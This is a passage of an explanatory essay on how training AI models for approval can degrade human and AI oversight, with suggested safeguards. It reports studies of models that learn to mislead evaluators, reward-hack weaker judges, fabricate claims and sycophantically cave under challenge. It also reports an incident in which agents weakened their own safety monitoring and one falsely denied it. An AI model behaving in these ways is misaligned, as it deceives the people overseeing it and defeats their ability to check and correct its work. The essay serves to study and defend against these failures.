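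Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment on how this affects people's checking, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw the model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

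For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two training signals, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one that imitated general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they simulated a hurried evaluator by rewarding programs that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and training signal | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted | Rise in approval |
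|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so the table shows roughly where the extra approvals went. On programming, approvals rose by 14.3 points and evaluation errors by 14.4, as they would if nearly every extra approval went to a wrong program. If the evaluators had only become more willing to approve, they would have approved more of the correct programs too. They therefore seem to have become worse at telling right from wrong, a more serious effect than most displays had in earlier experiments. In the first reading setting, they did worse than chance. They spent about as long on the outputs as before, so they had not become lazier.

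*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) later examined the code and found serious problems. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the answer. The grader that supplied the reward was not given the passage. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the grader could not have detected it if it had, so it is unsurprising that the model learned to sound correct.

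Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with general preferences, using full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so the model learned to do the task. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, with about a third of the problems cut short. They do not dispute the general risk and say that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading models in practice.

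The critique makes the experiment poor evidence about how much ordinary training misleads people. The experiment is still informative about the narrower case where the model can't do the task and the grader can't see the facts. An overseer who reads only an agent's summary is in much the same position as that grader.

Later evidence comes mainly from AI judges. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics. A weaker Gemini model judged its solutions, and the training did not use the correct answers. Accuracy rose to a peak of about 73%, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising and the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

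The judge's written assessments also shrank, from about 3,000 words to 500, and became more superficial. The judge did not change during the experiment, so the solutions it read must have caused this. This is the closest result here to an AI causing itself to be checked less. The AI did not need to aim for that, because training rewarded whatever won approval. A human judge might have responded differently. Without an answer key, a developer could not have seen when accuracy began to fall, because approval was still rising.

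Rewarding persuasion alone has a stronger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a receiver's beliefs. With stubborn receivers, the models' fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The models used false information less often with neutral receivers, which suggests that scepticism offers little protection to someone who can't check the claims.

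*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found, reassuringly, that when an AI judge rewarded wrong answers, those mistakes did not carry over to new questions. However, how often the model answered and which kinds of question it gave up on did carry over. This problem is subtler because an overseer has nothing to review where the model has stopped answering, and neither the model's accuracy nor its overall refusal rate would reveal the gap.

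### Summaries written by the system under review

Users often learn what an agent did from the agent itself. Even a display designed by someone else can pass on the agent's mistakes, as happened in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface, where check marks repeated the agent's claims.

Approval training could make such accounts more misleading. Before training, Wen and colleagues' reading-comprehension model often defended wrong answers with nonsensical evidence or contradicted itself. Afterwards, it invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently. Training also made incorrect programs harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was easier to recognize as wrong, even though it passed 58.3%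 of the full set.

Questioning the system about its work isn't an independent check either. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models may treat a request to reconsider as evidence that they were wrong, and give in even when the person is mistaken. This looks to the overseer like a genuine correction. A biologist who doubts a sound analysis could ask the agent about it, get an apology and a worse analysis, and conclude that her oversight had worked.

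There is fairly strong evidence that AI-written accounts contain errors and that people accept them. It is less clear how often these accounts favour the system that wrote them. Any summary has to leave most things out, and an agent that omits a doubtful choice may simply not have recognised it as doubtful.

### Reports meant to reduce checking

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during two coding tasks and that one had then falsely denied it. OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, but it has no "satisfying explanation". The company has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

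The denial misinformed the user, whatever its cause. But agents often make false statements about their work, so one false denial is weak evidence that the agent intended to avoid checks.

None of the studies described here shows a model redesigning an oversight interface to lower scrutiny. A convincing test would let a model choose among formats for presenting its work, some of which make errors harder to find. A model that always chose those formats might have learned that people like them. If it chose them mainly when its work was faulty, there would be much better evidence that it was deliberately trying to lower scrutiny.

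Tools for detecting deliberate deception may not catch the unintended kind. Wen and colleagues tested a method for detecting deception from a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly (AUC 0.993) on a model that researchers had secretly built to write flawed programs, but did little better than chance on the model trained for approval. A model could therefore pass such a check and still have learned to mislead its evaluators.

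### Does persuasion run out?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still expect little harm, because more persuasion may soon stop working and reviewers can get help from other AI systems.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* supports the idea that persuasion has limits. Its 320 participants guessed people's incomes or whether students would pass a course, using predictions from GPT-4o that were right roughly 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

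The researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more and decide less accurately. Accuracy did not meaningfully change. People followed the AI more with a neutral explanation than with none (p = 0.03), but the increase with a mildly persuasive explanation was not statistically significant. With extremely persuasive explanations, people took longer to decide, and their reliance fell back towards the level for predictions alone, perhaps because they found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

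In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones, so the explanations may have made people worse at telling the two apart. Of the 80 people who saw each display, 24 were more accurate than the AI with the prediction alone and 25 with a neutral explanation, compared with 18 with mild persuasion and 19 with extreme persuasion. Those differences could easily be due to chance.

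The researchers told the model in this experiment to be persuasive. A model that had instead learned through training what persuades its reviewers would presumably drop the exaggerated language if it didn't persuade them. The explanations in the experiment also honestly supported the AI's actual predictions. The same paper cites a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones did.

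### One persuasive adviser or two

Help from other AI systems is more promising. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, people answered questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Some had a single AI adviser that could read the story and argued for one of two answers, the wrong one half the time. Others read a debate in which two AIs argued for opposite answers. People were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with one adviser, and 88% after reading a debate.

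Khan and colleagues then made the AIs more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive arguments made judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard a debate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the extra skill. The judges in this comparison were AIs, so people might respond differently.

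Debate probably helped because each side could bring up what the other left out. When a single adviser misled people, it was usually because they had failed to draw out the key quotations from the story. Debate also depended on software that marked a quotation as genuine only if it matched the text exactly. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, the losing side could have invented a different story and the judge would have had no way to know.

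Later results are mixed. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because the raters could search for evidence themselves, which Khan and colleagues' judges could not do.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic significantly improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings. There, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected right ones about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. Those judges also checked the answers much less after seeing the critic's opinion, and treated that opinion as testimony instead of testing it. With only five pairings, it is hard to know which of these two differences mattered.

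Kenton and colleagues used debate during training. With a critic arguing against each solution, the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones stayed steady for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge, winning nearly every time by writing more when its arguments had no length limit. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error.

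AI reviewers can also be persuaded. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models changed their answers more often when a challenge included more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. On balance, models corrected more mistakes when they acted as a judge than when they responded to a user's challenge.

The sceptic therefore seems right that stronger rhetoric brings diminishing returns, and partly right about assistance. A second system helps if it can find errors the reviewer would miss and the reviewer can check what it reports. Neither point covers omissions, which can mislead without any rhetoric, as they did in Chen and colleagues' hiring experiment.

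### Keeping the display independent

The most direct safeguard is to build the display independently of the system under review. For the ECG doctor, a separate program could measure the gaps between heartbeats and mark them on the tracing. The marks would show the real gaps even if the diagnostic software were wrong. If the diagnostic software controls the highlighting instead, it will probably highlight features that fit its own diagnosis.

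A separate program can't show information that only the diagnostic software has, such as its confidence, and it takes extra work to build. It also has to use the original data, because a second model that only rewrites the first model's account will repeat its omissions.

For agents, the equivalent is to use records the agent did not write, such as a database's own log of changes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, advises them to preserve records of an agent's tool calls when monitoring stops the agent, and to have the operator compare the agent's actions with the intended work. The agent should also not have permission to alter these records or stop the recording. The October incidents suggest that telling an agent to leave monitoring alone may not be enough.

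Genuine records can still mislead if the system under review chooses which ones to show. Wen and colleagues' model sometimes supported wrong answers with real extracts from the passage, and even evaluators who checked the extracts against the text had difficulty recognizing that they were misleading. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker also chose its own quotations, and these did no harm when its verdict was wrong, but it was checking sentences and had not given an answer of its own to support. When the full record is too long to read, an opposing system could choose some of the extracts, or an auditor could select some at random.

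Developers should also avoid training a model on its overseers' approval. OpenAI similarly aims not to grade reasoning traces during training, because it expects that enough pressure would make them harder to monitor. It has reported accidentally grading them with several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

The ECG software could learn from the diagnosis that later tests confirm, instead of from whether the doctor accepted its suggestion. Confirmed diagnoses would also show where the system went wrong, which is the obvious argument for training on overrides. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. No such substitute exists for work with no confirmed answer, such as judging the promise of a health venture. Training with a critic might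 limit the damage there, though Kenton and colleagues have tested it only on mathematics.

The same rule should apply to designers. If a vendor chooses displays by how often doctors accept the diagnosis, doctors' approval shapes the interface even if it is never used to train the model. The vendor could instead choose displays by the share of deliberately inserted errors that doctors override, as long as it keeps changing the errors so that nobody can tune the display to a fixed set.
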